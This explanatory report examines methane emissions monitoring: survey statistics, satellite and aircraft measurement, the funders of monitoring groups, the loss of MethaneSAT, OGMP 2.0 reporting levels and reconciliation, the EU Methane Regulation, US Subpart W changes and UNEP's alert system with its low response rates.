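The method is right on average, but if each site has a 14% chance of yielding a plume, 22% of ten-site surveys (0.86¹⁰) find nothing, and an operator could present that result as proof of a clean field. A survey of 1,000 similar sites would find about 140 plumes, give or take 11, and its estimate would typically be within about 8% of the truth.

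The correction also depends on knowing the chance of detection. If wind lowers that chance to 50% but the correction still divides by 0.7, the average comes out at 286 instead of 400, and more flights would not reveal the mistake.

### Scaling snapshots up to a year

Industry groups object that surveys catch sites at their worst and treat those readings as typical of the year, according to Live in the Future. The article cites GHGSat data in which oil and gas sites emitted detectable plumes only 16% of the time. A site that emits 500 kilograms an hour during that 16% and nothing otherwise averages 80 kilograms an hour, so multiplying that 500-kilogram rate by the hours in a year overstates the annual total about sixfold.

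Scaling a single measurement up to a full year can greatly overstate an individual site's emissions. On 9 October 2024, the Tanager-1 satellite measured 7,100 kilograms of methane an hour from a leaking pipeline in the Permian. At that rate, the pipeline would emit about 62,000 tonnes in a year. Aircraft flew over it several times that month and measured an average of 4,200 kilograms an hour over ten days, or about 1,000 tonnes in total. By 24 October the operator had reported a repair, and the satellite found no methane there. The leak may have begun before the first flight, but the annual estimate would still be far too high.

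The objection is much weaker for a region, because a survey of many sites also includes those that aren't emitting at the time. In the example of ten sites, the nine without a plume count as zero, so the average comes out right without assuming that the tenth emits all year. Carbon Mapper does the same with repeated images of a single source by recording clear passes on which it found no plume. If three of ten passes show plumes averaging 500 kilograms an hour, the source's average is 150. Leaving out the seven empty passes would give 500, which is the error that industry describes.

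The omission of small sources also pushes point-source totals down, so a bias towards large events need not make the overall total too high.

MacKay and colleagues accept part of the objection to their MethaneAIR estimate. They point out that each two-hour flight samples only one day, that some basins had only one flight, and that they assumed constant emissions to calculate their annual total. They call for repeated flights throughout the year. However, most of their estimates agreed well with earlier ones from the ground, aircraft and satellites, generally made two to four years before. That would be unlikely if the flights had mostly caught unusual peaks. The agreement is weaker evidence about night-time emissions, because the earlier aircraft and satellite studies also generally relied on daytime measurements.

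Checking one company's annual figure for one site is therefore far harder than checking a basin's inventory. If a site emits 20% of the time, like those in the example, and has a 70% chance of being detected when it does, a survey would need about 100 clear passes to bring the typical error down to 25%. Errors in the wind estimates would raise that number. Even if every pass were clear, 100 passes would take nearly two years at one a week, or three to seven months for GHGSat, which passes every day or two.

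## The groups that watch emissions from outside

Hardly anyone can pay for a hundred satellite passes over a single oil site, so which sites outsiders check, and who sees the results, depends largely on who funds the satellites. The best-known groups get their money in quite different ways:

| Group | Who pays | What it publishes free | What it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Defense Fund (MethaneSAT) | Donors and the New Zealand government | Emission maps, still online | Nothing |
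| Carbon Mapper, with Planet Labs | Donors, the state of California and Planet's customers | Individual plumes, from 30 days after the image | Planet sells satellite data to governments and companies |
| GHGSat | Investors and customers | A small part of its data | Measurements of sites, to oil and gas companies and governments |
| Kayrros | Investors and customers | Some findings, in research papers | Analysis, to energy companies, investors and governments |
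| SRON | Mainly the Dutch government and research grants | Weekly maps of large plumes, and research papers | Nothing |
| Climate TRACE | Donors | Monthly estimates for individual sites, about two months later | Nothing |

Kayrros, a French company, owns no satellites and works mostly from public images. Climate TRACE is a coalition of non-profit groups and researchers that former US vice-president Al Gore helped to found. It estimates emissions from power stations, factories and other sites, mostly using signs of activity rather than measurements of the gas itself.

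Carbon Mapper has the most mixed funding. Planet Labs, which sells satellite images, owns and operates the Tanager satellites. In 2024 a climate philanthropy led the funding for a $20 million licence that gives Carbon Mapper their data until 2030 (Planet Labs' *Planet to Provide Carbon Mapper, Inc. with Hyperspectral Data Until 2030*, 2024). Carbon Mapper also has a $95 million contract with California over several years, with Planet as its subcontractor (Planet Labs' *Planet Awarded as a Subcontractor for $95M California Satellite Data Purchase Program*). eoPortal, a reference site on satellite missions, describes Planet's commercial sales as key to building and maintaining the constellation.

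In February 2025, Carbon Mapper began routinely publishing plumes detected by Tanager (Carbon Mapper, 2025). The free data are for noncommercial use, so a company that wants them sooner or for business presumably has to buy them. By October 2026, Carbon Mapper's website showed 15,200 plumes from 5,400 sources (Pollution Online, *Tanager 2 Launch To Scale Up Carbon Mapper's Methane Impact*, 2026).

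### From a region to a site

Analysts often use two satellites in turn, because no single satellite can both search the whole world every day and pick out one leaking tank. SRON searches data from TROPOMI, an instrument on a European public satellite that passes over nearly everywhere daily. One of its 7-kilometre pixels covers about 49 square kilometres, which in an oil field can contain dozens of wells belonging to several companies. A higher-resolution satellite, such as one of GHGSat's, then observes the area. GHGSat's pixels are 25 metres wide, so about 78,000 would fit inside one of TROPOMI's.

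In a study published in 2022, SRON and GHGSat researchers used TROPOMI data to identify high methane over Buenos Aires, Delhi, Lahore and Mumbai. They used GHGSat images to trace part of it to individual landfills.

A high-resolution satellite has too much ground to cover without a tip about where to look. A GHGSat image covers roughly 144 square kilometres, so imaging all the world's land once would take about a million of them. TROPOMI can provide tips, but it detects only the very largest leaks and misses most of those that GHGSat could measure. Sentinel-2 can detect some of these smaller leaks, down to about 1,000 kilograms an hour in good conditions. No public satellite routinely searches the whole world for leaks below that size, so someone has to choose the targets. For a commercial satellite, that is usually a paying customer. A region may therefore have few known leaks because customers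 have bought few images of it.

GHGSat plans to launch a more sensitive satellite in early 2028, which should detect leaks half the size of those its current satellites can detect and double its coverage (Boucher, 2026, *GHGSat second-generation satellite to spot smaller methane leaks*). The new satellite would not change who chooses the targets.

### The loss of MethaneSAT

EDF's MethaneSAT cost $88 million, and its funders included Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to *Satellite tracking oil and gas emissions goes dark* (Webb, 2025). New Zealand's business ministry (MBIE) reports in *New Zealand's investment in MethaneSAT* that the country spent NZ$29 million on the mission and related work between 2020 and 2025.

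MethaneSAT launched in March 2024. On 20 June 2025 it passed normally over a ground station in Svalbard, Norway, but 56 minutes later controllers could not contact it over Antarctica, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine. They made nearly 400 attempts to reach it over 21 days. Photographs from other spacecraft or telescopes showed the satellite intact, according to BARSC, a British association of remote-sensing companies. MethaneSAT's own investigation concluded that a single event had disabled either the flight computer or the power system, but could not establish the cause.

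The MethaneSAT mission had no second satellite, so one fault ended its measurements after little more than a year of data. Steven Wofsy of Harvard, who led the research, said the team already had enough to map emissions (Harvard Gazette's *Methane tracking satellite lost in space* (2025)). EDF's later comparison of 45 producing regions supports that, and anyone can still download the data through MethaneSAT's *Data* page. But the satellite can no longer show whether emissions from those regions are rising or falling, and a regulator would need to know that to judge whether a company or country is keeping a promise to cut them.

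In New Zealand, the failure led to a dispute about how open the mission had been. The University of Auckland had expected to take control of the satellite in March 2025, but the handover was delayed for months, and contact with the satellite was lost days before the new date. The physicist Richard Easther accused the government of ignoring warning signs, according to Corporate Knights, a business magazine. In January 2026 a professor called for the Auditor-General to investigate because documents suggested that the responsible minister and the media had received conflicting information (Rennie (2026), in *Professor urges probe into $30m MethaneSAT mission*).

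The ministry responded that nothing New Zealand did or failed to do would have changed the outcome, and that the sensor had worked exceptionally well (MBIE's *MethaneSAT Report*). Its view of the management deserves some caution because it was defending its own investment. Outsiders can check its claim about the sensor against the public measurements.

Tanager-2 launched on 1 October 2026, so losing one satellite would now reduce Carbon Mapper's coverage without ending it. With two satellites, Carbon Mapper will also find more leaks even if emissions stay the same. Schmeisser and Gordon (2026) note in *The More We Look, the More We Find* that better detection might raise emission estimates. Their organisation, RMI, belongs to the coalition behind the satellites.

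### Public stations and satellites

Private groups could not easily replace public monitoring. NOAA's flask network, which first revealed the slower decline of CFC-11, sends its air samples to the Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder. The Trump administration has twice asked Congress to abolish the NOAA research office that runs the laboratory. The administration's 2027 budget request would end funding for the whole network, including Mauna Loa, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, told the hearing that much of the agency's internal research would move to other offices and that the cuts would fall mainly on outside research.

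Congress refused the first request, giving NOAA $6.17 billion for 2026 and keeping 55 NASA missions that the administration had wanted to end, according to Eos. For 2027, a House committee's bill would cut the NOAA research office by 2% but direct the agency to keep its laboratories open (Congressional Research Service, *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations*, 2026). A Senate draft released in November would also keep the office (Gerard, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather*, 2026) and give NOAA $6.2 billion (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). The draft still needed votes in both houses in mid-November. Congress had passed a stopgap in September to fund the government until 11 December 2026 (Smith, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the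 President*, 2026).

Agencies do not always receive approved money on time. In early 2026 the White House budget office told NASA to pause approved funding for several science missions, according to the radio station KNKX (2026). In April, a pause in federal grants forced the Boulder laboratory to furlough staff until the government released the funds on 16 April. NOAA's workforce shrank by about a tenth between 2024 and 2026.

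Such interruptions matter more for an atmospheric record than for most research, because scientists cannot collect missed air samples later. With missing samples, scientists would have taken even longer to detect the new CFC-11 emissions.

NASA's two Orbiting Carbon Observatories, OCO-2 and OCO-3, measure carbon dioxide from space. In 2025 the administration proposed ending both, although a 2023 review had found OCO-2 in excellent condition with enough fuel to last until 2040 (Inside Climate News' *Will NASA Kill a Pair of Critical Climate Satellites?*). NASA employees said the agency's leaders were looking for private backers, according to Eos.

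In August 2026, NASA signed agreements for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) to operate both missions for up to five years (NASA, 2026). NASA does not pay Caltech for the work, so the measurements now depend partly on a private university's ability to fund them. Caltech says the data will stay public.

TROPOMI and Sentinel-2 belong to the European Union's Copernicus programme, so American cuts do not threaten them directly. SRON and Kayrros rely heavily on both, and GHGSat often relies on TROPOMI to know where to look.

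### Selling to the companies under observation

GHGSat sells measurements to oil and gas companies whose sites it can also observe for governments and researchers. The investment fund of the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative, a group of 12 large oil companies, invested in GHGSat in 2020. Carbon Mapper also works with the Initiative, which helps it contact local operators about leaks. These ties might tempt an analyst to report a lower emission rate, or a company to keep an awkward result private.

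Blind tests are fairly good evidence that commercial ties have not distorted the measurements much. For a leak of 500 kilograms an hour, GHGSat's average estimate in the 2025 tests was slightly low and Carbon Mapper's was slightly high. These errors are in the directions a suspicious reader might expect, but they are small compared with the scatter in individual estimates.

A blind test can't reveal results that nobody publishes. Suppose an oil company buys satellite images of 100 of its sites and releases only the 80 that show no methane. Those 80 readings may all be accurate, but the public won't learn about the methane detected at the other 20 sites. To detect this, outsiders need to know how many images the satellite took and which ones stayed private. Carbon Mapper's records of clear passes without a plume provide some of this information. When an operator buys images of its own sites,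 the contract usually determines whether anyone else can see them.

### Complaints from emitters

Operators object that a group can publish a plume before the company has had a chance to check it or reply. Carbon Mapper's delay before publishing gives some protection if the company hears about the plume promptly. According to its slides, Carbon Mapper reported the large Permian pipeline leak in October 2024 on the day it detected it, about a month before the normal publication date. But since 2025 it has delivered or supported only a little over 460 notifications in the United States, compared with 5,400 published sources worldwide. Most operators on the map have therefore probably had no direct notice from Carbon Mapper, though a regulator or the UN may have told some of them.

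A notice also doesn't guarantee a reply. US rules have required oil and gas companies to respond to qualifying reports from outside groups, but the administration plans to remove that requirement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Touts Second Methane-Detecting Satellite* (2026).

Naming the wrong operator is a more serious error. An analyst can get a plume's coordinates from an image but has to match them to a company using maps of wells, pipelines and leases. Those maps may be out of date, and one company's pipeline can cross another's well site. The problem is worse with a low-resolution satellite. The inversion near Heilbronn had a similar limitation and could not by itself connect the SF6 to Solvay's factory.

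The blind tests in Arizona couldn't measure how often analysts name the wrong operator, because every team knew where the gas would be released. Such an error doesn't change a basin's total emissions, but a regulator relying on it could penalize the wrong company, so regulators should confirm the source on the ground before imposing a penalty.

Companies also point out that some of the groups, including the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), campaign for regulation. When EDF announced its MethaneAIR results in 2024, it called even the lowest loss rates "unacceptably high" and urged EPA and the states to put new methane rules into effect quickly. The full scientific paper came out about two years later.

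The measurements show little sign of exaggeration. The announced emissions from the surveyed basins were 7.5 million tonnes a year, slightly below the figure in the paper. EDF's average loss rate is also well below the rate Sherwin's team found, although the two surveys covered different areas.

EDF's aims are easier to see in its choice of comparisons. Its headline claim was that emissions were over four times EPA's estimate, a ratio that was correct for the surveyed basins but far above the likely national one. EDF also said that operators were emitting at eight times "their own" target of 0.2%. Fifty companies worldwide had adopted that target, but the measured average included many operators that had not.

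The groups usually answer charges of bias by publishing their methods and submitting them to peer review. Carbon Mapper has described its calculations in detail, and researchers can reanalyse MethaneSAT's data without EDF's permission. Reviewers can catch a bad wind estimate or a faulty correction for farms and landfills, but they don't control what the groups say in press releases. MethaneSAT's accuracy is also less certain than that of GHGSat or Tanager-1, because MethaneSAT has no blind-test results.

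## From emission factors to measured methane reports, 2020 to 2026

By 2020, surveys had so often found official methane figures to be too low that some regulators and oil companies began to change how companies calculate them. That year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the European Commission and a group of oil and gas companies launched the Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0), a voluntary standard under which members gradually replace generic emission factors with measurements. The EU wrote much of this approach into law in 2024. The United States revised its reporting rule the same year, and the Trump administration is now trying to undo the revision.

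### The five levels of OGMP 2.0

An OGMP 2.0 training presentation (2025) uses simple formulas to describe the five reporting levels. Each level applies to an "asset", which can be a single processing plant or a group of wells.

| Level | What the company does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Applies one generic factor to the whole asset | Gas produced × the country's average emissions per unit of gas |
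| 2 | Applies generic factors to categories such as venting and flaring | The Level 1 figure × the share usually vented |
| 3 | Applies generic factors to each type of equipment | Hours a compressor ran × the standard rate for that type |
| 4 | Uses measurements or engineering calculations specific to its own equipment | Hours a compressor ran × the rate measured on a sample of its compressors |
| 5 | Compares the Level 4 total with a measurement of the whole site and resolves any difference | See the gas plant below |

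A company can move from Level 1 to Level 3, listing every compressor and valve, and still report half its true emissions because the emission factors remain generic. Level 4 corrects the factors but still misses any source the company hasn't listed. Level 5 adds site measurements to detect those sources.

Members have three years to reach the top standard at sites they operate and five years at joint ventures that other companies run. They need Level 5 only for the assets that produce 95% of their emissions. Within an asset, Level 4 methods must cover at least 70% of the methane, and a company that covers less than 90% has to justify it. The company calculates these percentages from its best existing data, which at first may be generic emission factors. If those factors underestimate a tank's emissions, the tank could therefore go unmeasured.

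### Reconciling two figures for one site

Companies call the comparison at Level 5 reconciliation. Suppose engineers at a gas plant estimate its methane at Level 4. They know of four sources and give each a 95% range, in tonnes a year:

| | First estimate | After investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Compressors | 120 ± 24 | 120 ± 24 |
| Gas-driven valve controllers | 60 ± 18 | 60 ± 18 |
| Storage tanks | 30 ± 15 | 30 ± 15 |
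| Flare | 90 ± 45 | 270 ± 60 |
| **Sum of sources** | **300 ± 56** | **480 ± 69** |
| **Site measurement** | **526 ± 130** | **526 ± 130** |
| **Difference** | **226 ± 142** | **46 ± 147** |

If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the range on the first sum is √(24² + 18² + 15² + 45²) = 56 tonnes. A contractor then flies a drone around the plant on 12 days spread over the year and measures an average of 60 kilograms an hour, or 526 tonnes a year. The two totals differ by 226 tonnes, well outside the combined range of √(56² + 130²) = 142 tonnes, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

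The drone's readings are highest near the flare. The engineers had assumed that the flare burns 98% of the 4,500 tonnes of methane it receives, which leaves 90 tonnes unburned. They measure it and find that it burns only 94%, which leaves 270 tonnes. With that correction, the two totals agree within their ranges. The company can then combine them, weighting each by one over the square of its uncertainty, and report about 490 ± 61 tonnes.

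If the company had skipped the investigation and combined the original totals in the same way, it would have reported about 335 tonnes. The engineers' estimate would have had the most weight because they had given it a narrow range, which was wrong. OGMP 2.0's *Reconciliation and Uncertainty (U&R) in methane emissions estimates for OGMP2.0* (2022) tells companies to look for the cause of a disagreement before they adjust the figure.

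The same arithmetic shows how a poor measurement can help a company pass. If the drone had flown only a few times and its result were 526 ± 250 tonnes, the combined range would be 256 tonnes and the difference of 226 would fall inside it. The company could conclude that the measurement agreed with its 300 tonnes and do nothing about the flare. Under the guidance, uncertainties should allow a sensible comparison, but there is no maximum, and the guidance is, in its own words, "not prescriptive". Envirotech Online notes that OGMP 2.0 doesn't specify how to measure a site, only that the method must be able to quantify emissions at the rates the company reports.

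Intermittent leaks make this worse, because a single visit will often miss them and appear to confirm an inventory that omits them. The guidance warns about rare, large events and about small samples that underestimate emissions. It recommends measuring more often where emissions vary, but lets the operator decide how many measurements are enough.

In February 2026, OGMP 2.0 approved a clarification that made its top level, Level 5, somewhat easier to reach (OGMP 2.0, 2026). An asset qualifies if the site measurement confirms the inventory, or if the company has investigated a discrepancy and learned enough to adjust its figures. In the second case, the company may update the source inventory a year later if it has a plan to do so. The delay is reasonable when an engineer needs a plant shutdown to inspect a flare, but it also means that the source inventory behind a Level 5 figure can contain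 a known error for a year.

The clarification also allows the same technology to supply both the source estimates and the site measurement, on conditions that include using independent datasets. The 2022 guidance required independent methods or technologies. If analysts consistently assume too little wind when they process aircraft surveys, all their emission estimates will be too low, and two datasets from such surveys will agree despite the error. UNEP's staff review companies' measurement plans and submitted data, so catching this kind of shared error depends largely on them.

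### The EU Methane Regulation

The EU's Regulation 2024/1787, in force since 4 August 2024, turns a similar sequence into legal duties. UNEP said in 2025 that OGMP 2.0 now forms the basis of EU methane rules, according to Argus Media's *Methane emissions reporting, response improves* (2025). As adopted, the regulation sets these dates:

| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Operators in the EU report methane from every source, using at least generic emission factors |
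| 5 February 2026 | They report specific estimates for each source at the assets they operate |
| 1 January 2027 | Importers must show that producers monitored emissions to an equivalent standard |
| 5 February 2027, then yearly by 31 May | EU operators add site measurements and compare them with their source estimates |
| 5 August 2028 | Importers report the methane intensity of the fuel's production |
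| 5 August 2030 | Fuel under new contracts must come in below a maximum intensity, which the Commission is to set |

Independent verifiers must check operators' reports, and operators must explain significant differences between source-level and site-level figures. The regulation also requires companies to search for leaks and repair them, and restricts venting and routine flaring.

The import rules matter more for world emissions because the EU buys most of its oil and gas from abroad. The 2027 duty covers crude oil, natural gas and coal bought under contracts signed or renewed after the regulation came into force. For older contracts, importers need only make reasonable efforts to meet it. An oil or gas producer outside the EU can meet the standard by reporting at OGMP 2.0's Level 5 with independent verification, or its country can have its own rules recognized as equivalent.

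This gives foreign producers a commercial reason to measure, even where their own government doesn't ask them to. The regulation also depends on importers being able to trace the fuel. A pipeline or export terminal mixes gas from hundreds of wells, so the buyer of a cargo may not know which producers supplied it or how they measured their emissions. By August 2026 the US oil lobby was campaigning against the regulation, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group at George Washington University that obtains government records.

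### The 2024 revision of Subpart W

Subpart W, the oil and gas section of the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, has existed since 2010. In 2023 it applied to nearly 2,300 facilities, which reported 322 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The Biden administration proposed major revisions that year and completed them in 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025.

The revised rule requires companies to report large release events, which are releases of at least 100 kilograms of methane an hour that no other part of the rule covers. The old categories had mostly left these out. If a stuck valve lets a tank vent 500 kilograms an hour for ten days, the operator has to add 120 tonnes to its annual report. The revision also extended reporting to more equipment, updated several emission factors, and let companies measure more of their equipment instead of using default rates.

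The revision addressed large events and outdated factors, two of the main reasons that aircraft surveys had exceeded EPA's figures. Its effect on the national total was less certain. In 2025 an industry consultant predicted that reported methane might rise four- to tenfold at some companies. Another consultant, speaking to a gas industry conference in spring 2026, expected reported methane to rise by roughly 16%. Both forecasts could be right if a few companies had been leaving out most of their emissions.

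A 16% rise would close only a fifth to two-fifths of the gap with independent estimates if true US oil and gas emissions are 1.4 to 1.8 times the official total, as the MethaneAIR data suggest. The comparison is loose because Subpart W covers only larger emitters, while EPA's national inventory is meant to cover all emitters.

### Industry objections

In August 2026, the National Security Archive and the climate news site DeSmog published EPA records that the Archive had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The records show that trade groups asked EPA to keep the overall reporting program but loosen its methane rules. The American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, wrote to the incoming Trump administration four days before the inauguration. It said its members relied on EPA's data to show their progress in reducing methane, and it asked for changes to Subpart W.

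One of those changes was "increased use of facility- and company-derived emission factors", along with advanced measurement technology. The National Security Archive reads this as a request for less federal oversight. On its face, though, the request resembles OGMP 2.0's Level 4. A company's own measured factors can be much more accurate than national averages, but they can also be less accurate if the company chooses which compressors to measure and nobody checks the sample. The letter alone doesn't show whether the association wanted better measurement or less oversight.

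Companies had reasons to dislike higher figures. At a private trade meeting in 2023, an energy analyst called the revision a "major PR headache" because firms would have to explain to investors why previously unreported emissions were now appearing. Reported emissions are also used to calculate a federal charge on methane above a certain level, though that charge is delayed until 2034. These remarks come from analysts and consultants and don't establish that any particular company knew its earlier reports were wrong.

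The Independent Petroleum Association of America, which represents smaller producers, complained to EPA that thousands of operators would have to pay for complicated calculations just to confirm that they were below the reporting threshold. The concern about cost is fair, but exempting small wells would leave out a large source. Low-producing wells supply only about 6% of US oil and gas output but emit around half of the sector's methane, according to studies cited by the National Security Archive.

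Industry was divided on the program itself. ExxonMobil, Shell and the American Petroleum Institute, the largest US oil trade group, asked EPA to preserve it. The institute argued that the data helped companies show progress and support claims for tax credits. Continental Resources, an oil producer, wanted the program abolished, while the Ohio Oil and Gas Association suggested making it voluntary.

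### The proposal to end US reporting

EPA's proposal of 16 September 2025 went well beyond what most of these companies had requested. It would permanently end reporting for 46 source categories, including power stations, steel mills and refineries, starting with 2025 emissions. For oil and gas, it would end reporting for local gas distribution and suspend it for the other nine segments until reporting year 2034. EPA estimated that the proposal would save $303 million a year.

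EPA first proposed postponing the 2025 reports to 10 June 2026, but the final notice in the Federal Register (2026) set the deadline at 30 October and deferred the rest of the proposal. The deadline mattered more than usual for methane because 2025 was the first year the revised Subpart W was in effect. If EPA cancelled the reports, there would be no national figures showing what the new methods changed.

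EQT, a major gas producer, has already reported higher methane emissions for 2025 and named the revised rule as one reason. An investor comparing EQT's figures for 2024 and 2025 therefore can't tell how much more methane escaped, if any.

In August 2026, the National Security Archive expected EPA to issue its final decision on the program any day. It also expected a separate proposal to rewrite Subpart W. On 20 October, ten days before the reports were due, the administration was promising new methane rules (Baddour 2026, *After a Decade of Efforts to Regulate Methane*).

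EPA staff warned in an internal briefing that states from Iowa to North Carolina use the program's data for their own inventories, and that replacing the data piecemeal if the program ended would lead to gaps and double counting. They also expected groups such as EDF to publish competing, less transparent inventories. A centre at the University of Texas at Austin is developing a voluntary substitute, the Open GHGRP, but companies can choose whether to report to it, and those with the worst leaks have the least reason to do so.

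American exporters may need better methane data just as their government stops collecting it. Without an official system that the EU could accept as equivalent, exporters would depend more on OGMP 2.0. Its members produce about half of US oil and gas, but only 13% of national production was reported at Level 5 in 2024.

### UNEP's October 2026 finding

On 15 October 2026, UNEP reported that 163 companies producing 43% of the world's oil and gas had joined OGMP 2.0, up from 153 companies producing 42% a year earlier. Measurement-based data now account for 69% of members' reported emissions, according to the partnership's own web page, *The Oil & Gas Methane Partnership 2.0*. Martin Krause, director of UNEP's climate change division, said that more than half of world production lacked credible methane measurement (The Queenslander's *Gas industry urged to pull 'emergency brake' on warming*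 (2026)).

That figure seems to come from counting everything outside the partnership as unmeasured, which is a little harsh. Some non-members may measure their emissions well without submitting the results to UNEP. Counting everything inside it as measured would be far too generous, though. In an analysis from March 2026, OGMP 2.0 (2026) found that only 7% of world production, from 238 assets, had reached Level 5 in 2024. It also gives forecasts, based on companies' own plans:

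| | At Level 5 in 2024 | Forecast for 2027 | Produced by OGMP 2.0 members in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 32% | 81% | 99% |
| United States | 13% | 38% | 50% |
| Brazil | 1% | 91% | 92% |
| Qatar | 0% | 68% | 97% |
| Turkmenistan | 0% | 1% | 9% |
| Iran | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| World | 7% | 26% | 43% |

Membership is low in some of the places where satellites have found the largest releases, particularly Turkmenistan and Iran. The world forecast rises only from 26% in 2027 to 28% in 2030, so most further progress after 2027 would have to come from new members.

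Measurement has helped some members find leaks they can fix. The Australian producer Woodside traced 70% of one facility's methane to three turbines, and running them differently might save 700 tonnes a year.

### Whether reports have moved closer to independent estimates

Reported emissions often rise when a company starts measuring, as expected from the independent surveys. EDF's *Leveling Up 2025* (2025), a review of members' disclosures, says that inventories with more measurements are higher at first but more accurate. EDF therefore advises investors to accept an increase while a company moves to Level 5 and to press for cuts afterwards. If investors punished the increase, companies would have a reason to keep using their old emission factors.

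The reported and estimated totals are still very far apart. OGMP 2.0's members reported about 2.5 million tonnes of methane. The International Energy Agency's *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025* puts the world's emissions at 45 million tonnes from oil and 36 million from gas. Members account for 43% of production, but their reported emissions are only about 3% of the IEA's estimate. For both totals to be right, non-members would have to emit about 24 times as much per unit of production as members.

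Part of that contrast is an artefact. The 43% includes fields for which new members haven't yet reported anything, and the agency's total, which is partly modelled, includes pipelines and city gas networks. Members are probably also cleaner than average, since a company with badly maintained wells has little to gain from joining. Even allowing for these differences, a factor of 24 is hard to believe.

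US data allow a narrower check on the members' reported total. MethaneAIR measured 7.9 million tonnes a year from oil and gas in 12 US basins in 2023. If half of that came from low-producing wells, none of them owned by members, and members emitted their proportional share of the rest, they would have released about 2 million tonnes in those basins alone. That would leave only half a million tonnes of their reported total for all their operations elsewhere. The total is probably too low unless members' US sites are several times cleaner than their neighbours'.

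Level 5 assets reported even lower methane intensity. In 2024 they emitted about 500,000 tonnes by their own account, or around 0.1% of the energy they produced, which OGMP 2.0 describes as 10 to 20 times below estimates of the world average. The 0.1% isn't directly comparable with the loss rates of 1.6% and 2.95% from US aerial surveys, because those divide methane by gas production alone, while the 0.1% also counts oil. Some of the difference is surely real, since the Level 5 group includes Norway's well-regulated offshore fields. It is unclear how much of the rest reflects good maintenance and how much reflects site measurements that missed intermittent leaks.

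An independent team could check Level 5 reports by repeatedly surveying a sample of the assets, without telling the operators when, and comparing the results with what the operators reported for each asset. This requires figures for individual assets, because the team can't compare its measurements of one field with a company total that combines fields in Texas, Nigeria and the North Sea. EDF has asked companies to publish more of these asset-level figures.

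## Satellite methane alerts and the lack of response, 2022 to 2026

UNEP uses satellites to look for the largest methane leaks, so it may also warn companies that have not joined OGMP 2.0. Its Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), launched in 2022, sends free warnings to governments and companies. MARS ran as a pilot in 2023 and has operated fully since 2024. By mid-2026, governments and companies had answered only 13% of the warnings, and UNEP had confirmed that emissions had ended at roughly 3% of the sites.

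### From satellite image to published alert

UNEP's International Methane Emissions Observatory runs MARS with data from more than 30 satellite instruments. Its staff processed about 224,000 images between January and August 2025, according to UNEP's *An Eye on Methane 2025* (2025). About 96% of the images came from Sentinel-2 and Landsat, which detect only very large leaks. Software flags possible plumes, and an analyst checks each one before UNEP sends a notice. The software finds 80–85% of the plumes that analysts later confirm (UNRIC's *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026)). The observatory's results in the 2025 blind tests suggest that a MARS alert very likely concerns a real leak, but that the lack of an alert is weak evidence that there is no leak.

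Analysts then trace the plume to a site, using sharper images if TROPOMI found it. They can sometimes date the start and end of a leak using other sensors that pass over daily. Until 2025, UNEP sent a notice for each plume. It now groups plumes by source, so the recipient can see how often a flare or tank has leaked.

Within 15 days of the satellite observation, UNEP sends the notice to a contact named by the government, called a focal point, and to the company if it belongs to OGMP 2.0. A company outside the partnership normally depends on its government to pass the notice on.

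The contact is supposed to investigate with the operator and write back. UNEP counts a reply as a response only if it contains detailed information about the release and any action taken. The reply doesn't have to report a repair, so an explanation that the release was planned and legal counts, even if similar releases will follow.

Mitigation has a stricter test. UNEP keeps watching the site and counts the source as mitigated once it can confirm that the emissions have stopped, so temporary fixes don't qualify. The count includes cases that MARS only verified, so alerts may not have prompted every repair. In 2026, for example, UNEP counted a flare in Iraq that went out of use when operators diverted the gas to a newer facility. *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* (Baker, 2026) reports that Eni, the field's lead operator, did not confirm that it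 had closed off that source.

Finally, UNEP publishes the alert on its Eye on Methane website, with a note of whether anyone replied and whether the emissions ended.

### Response rates from 2024 to 2026

| | Alerts sent since launch | Response rate | Sources mitigated since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 1,200 | 1% | 6 |
| October 2025 | over 3,500 | 12% | 25 |
| June–July 2026 | over 5,000 | 13% | over 40 |
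| November 2026 | – | – | 46 |

The first two percentages are shares of different things. UNEP's *Methane emissions tracking system proves its worth* (2024) reports 15 responses to 1,200 notices, each about a single plume, whereas the 12% is a share of sources. UNEP puts the unanswered 88% at over 900 sources, which implies a little more than 1,000 sources in all, about 125 of them with a reply.

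Switching from counting plumes to counting sources can change the response rate a lot. Suppose UNEP sends nine notices about one unlit flare and one notice about a leaking valve, and only the valve's operator replies. The response rate is 10% by plume but 50% by source. The reported twelvefold rise in the rate is therefore unreliable. The number of plumes that received a reply still rose more than eightfold, from 15 to at least 125, because each of the 125 answered sources must involve at least one plume.

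Progress since then has been slow. UNEP (2026) reported the 13% figure in June as a share of alerts, but it is probably still a share of sources. *Three years of UNEP's Methane Alert and Response System* (Irakulis-Loitxate, Demeter and colleagues, 2026) reports feedback on more than 170 of over 1,500 sources, or about 11%.

The 46 mitigated sources are about 3% of those 1,500, or slightly less if the total has grown since. This low share makes the response look worse than it is. Irakulis-Loitxate, who works on MARS, and colleagues found from the feedback that most detected plumes came from short, permitted events, such as planned work and emergency releases. Such events may leave nothing to repair. But the feedback came only from the minority who replied, and the explanation relies largely on what operators told UNEP.

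At the COP31 climate summit in November 2026, UNEP compared the results with taking 26 million cars off the road for a year (Sustainability Online's *Action to address methane emissions equivalent to taking 26 million cars off* (2026)). That figure seems to count gas that had already escaped. According to Baker, the first 41 sources had released 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. UNEP estimated that the next five had released 125,000 tonnes, equivalent to 2.5 million cars, or 20 cars per tonne. At that rate, 26 million cars correspond to 1.3 million tonnes, nearly the same as the total the 46 sources emitted before they stopped. How much methane the repairs saved depends on how long the leaks would otherwise have lasted, which nobody can measure.

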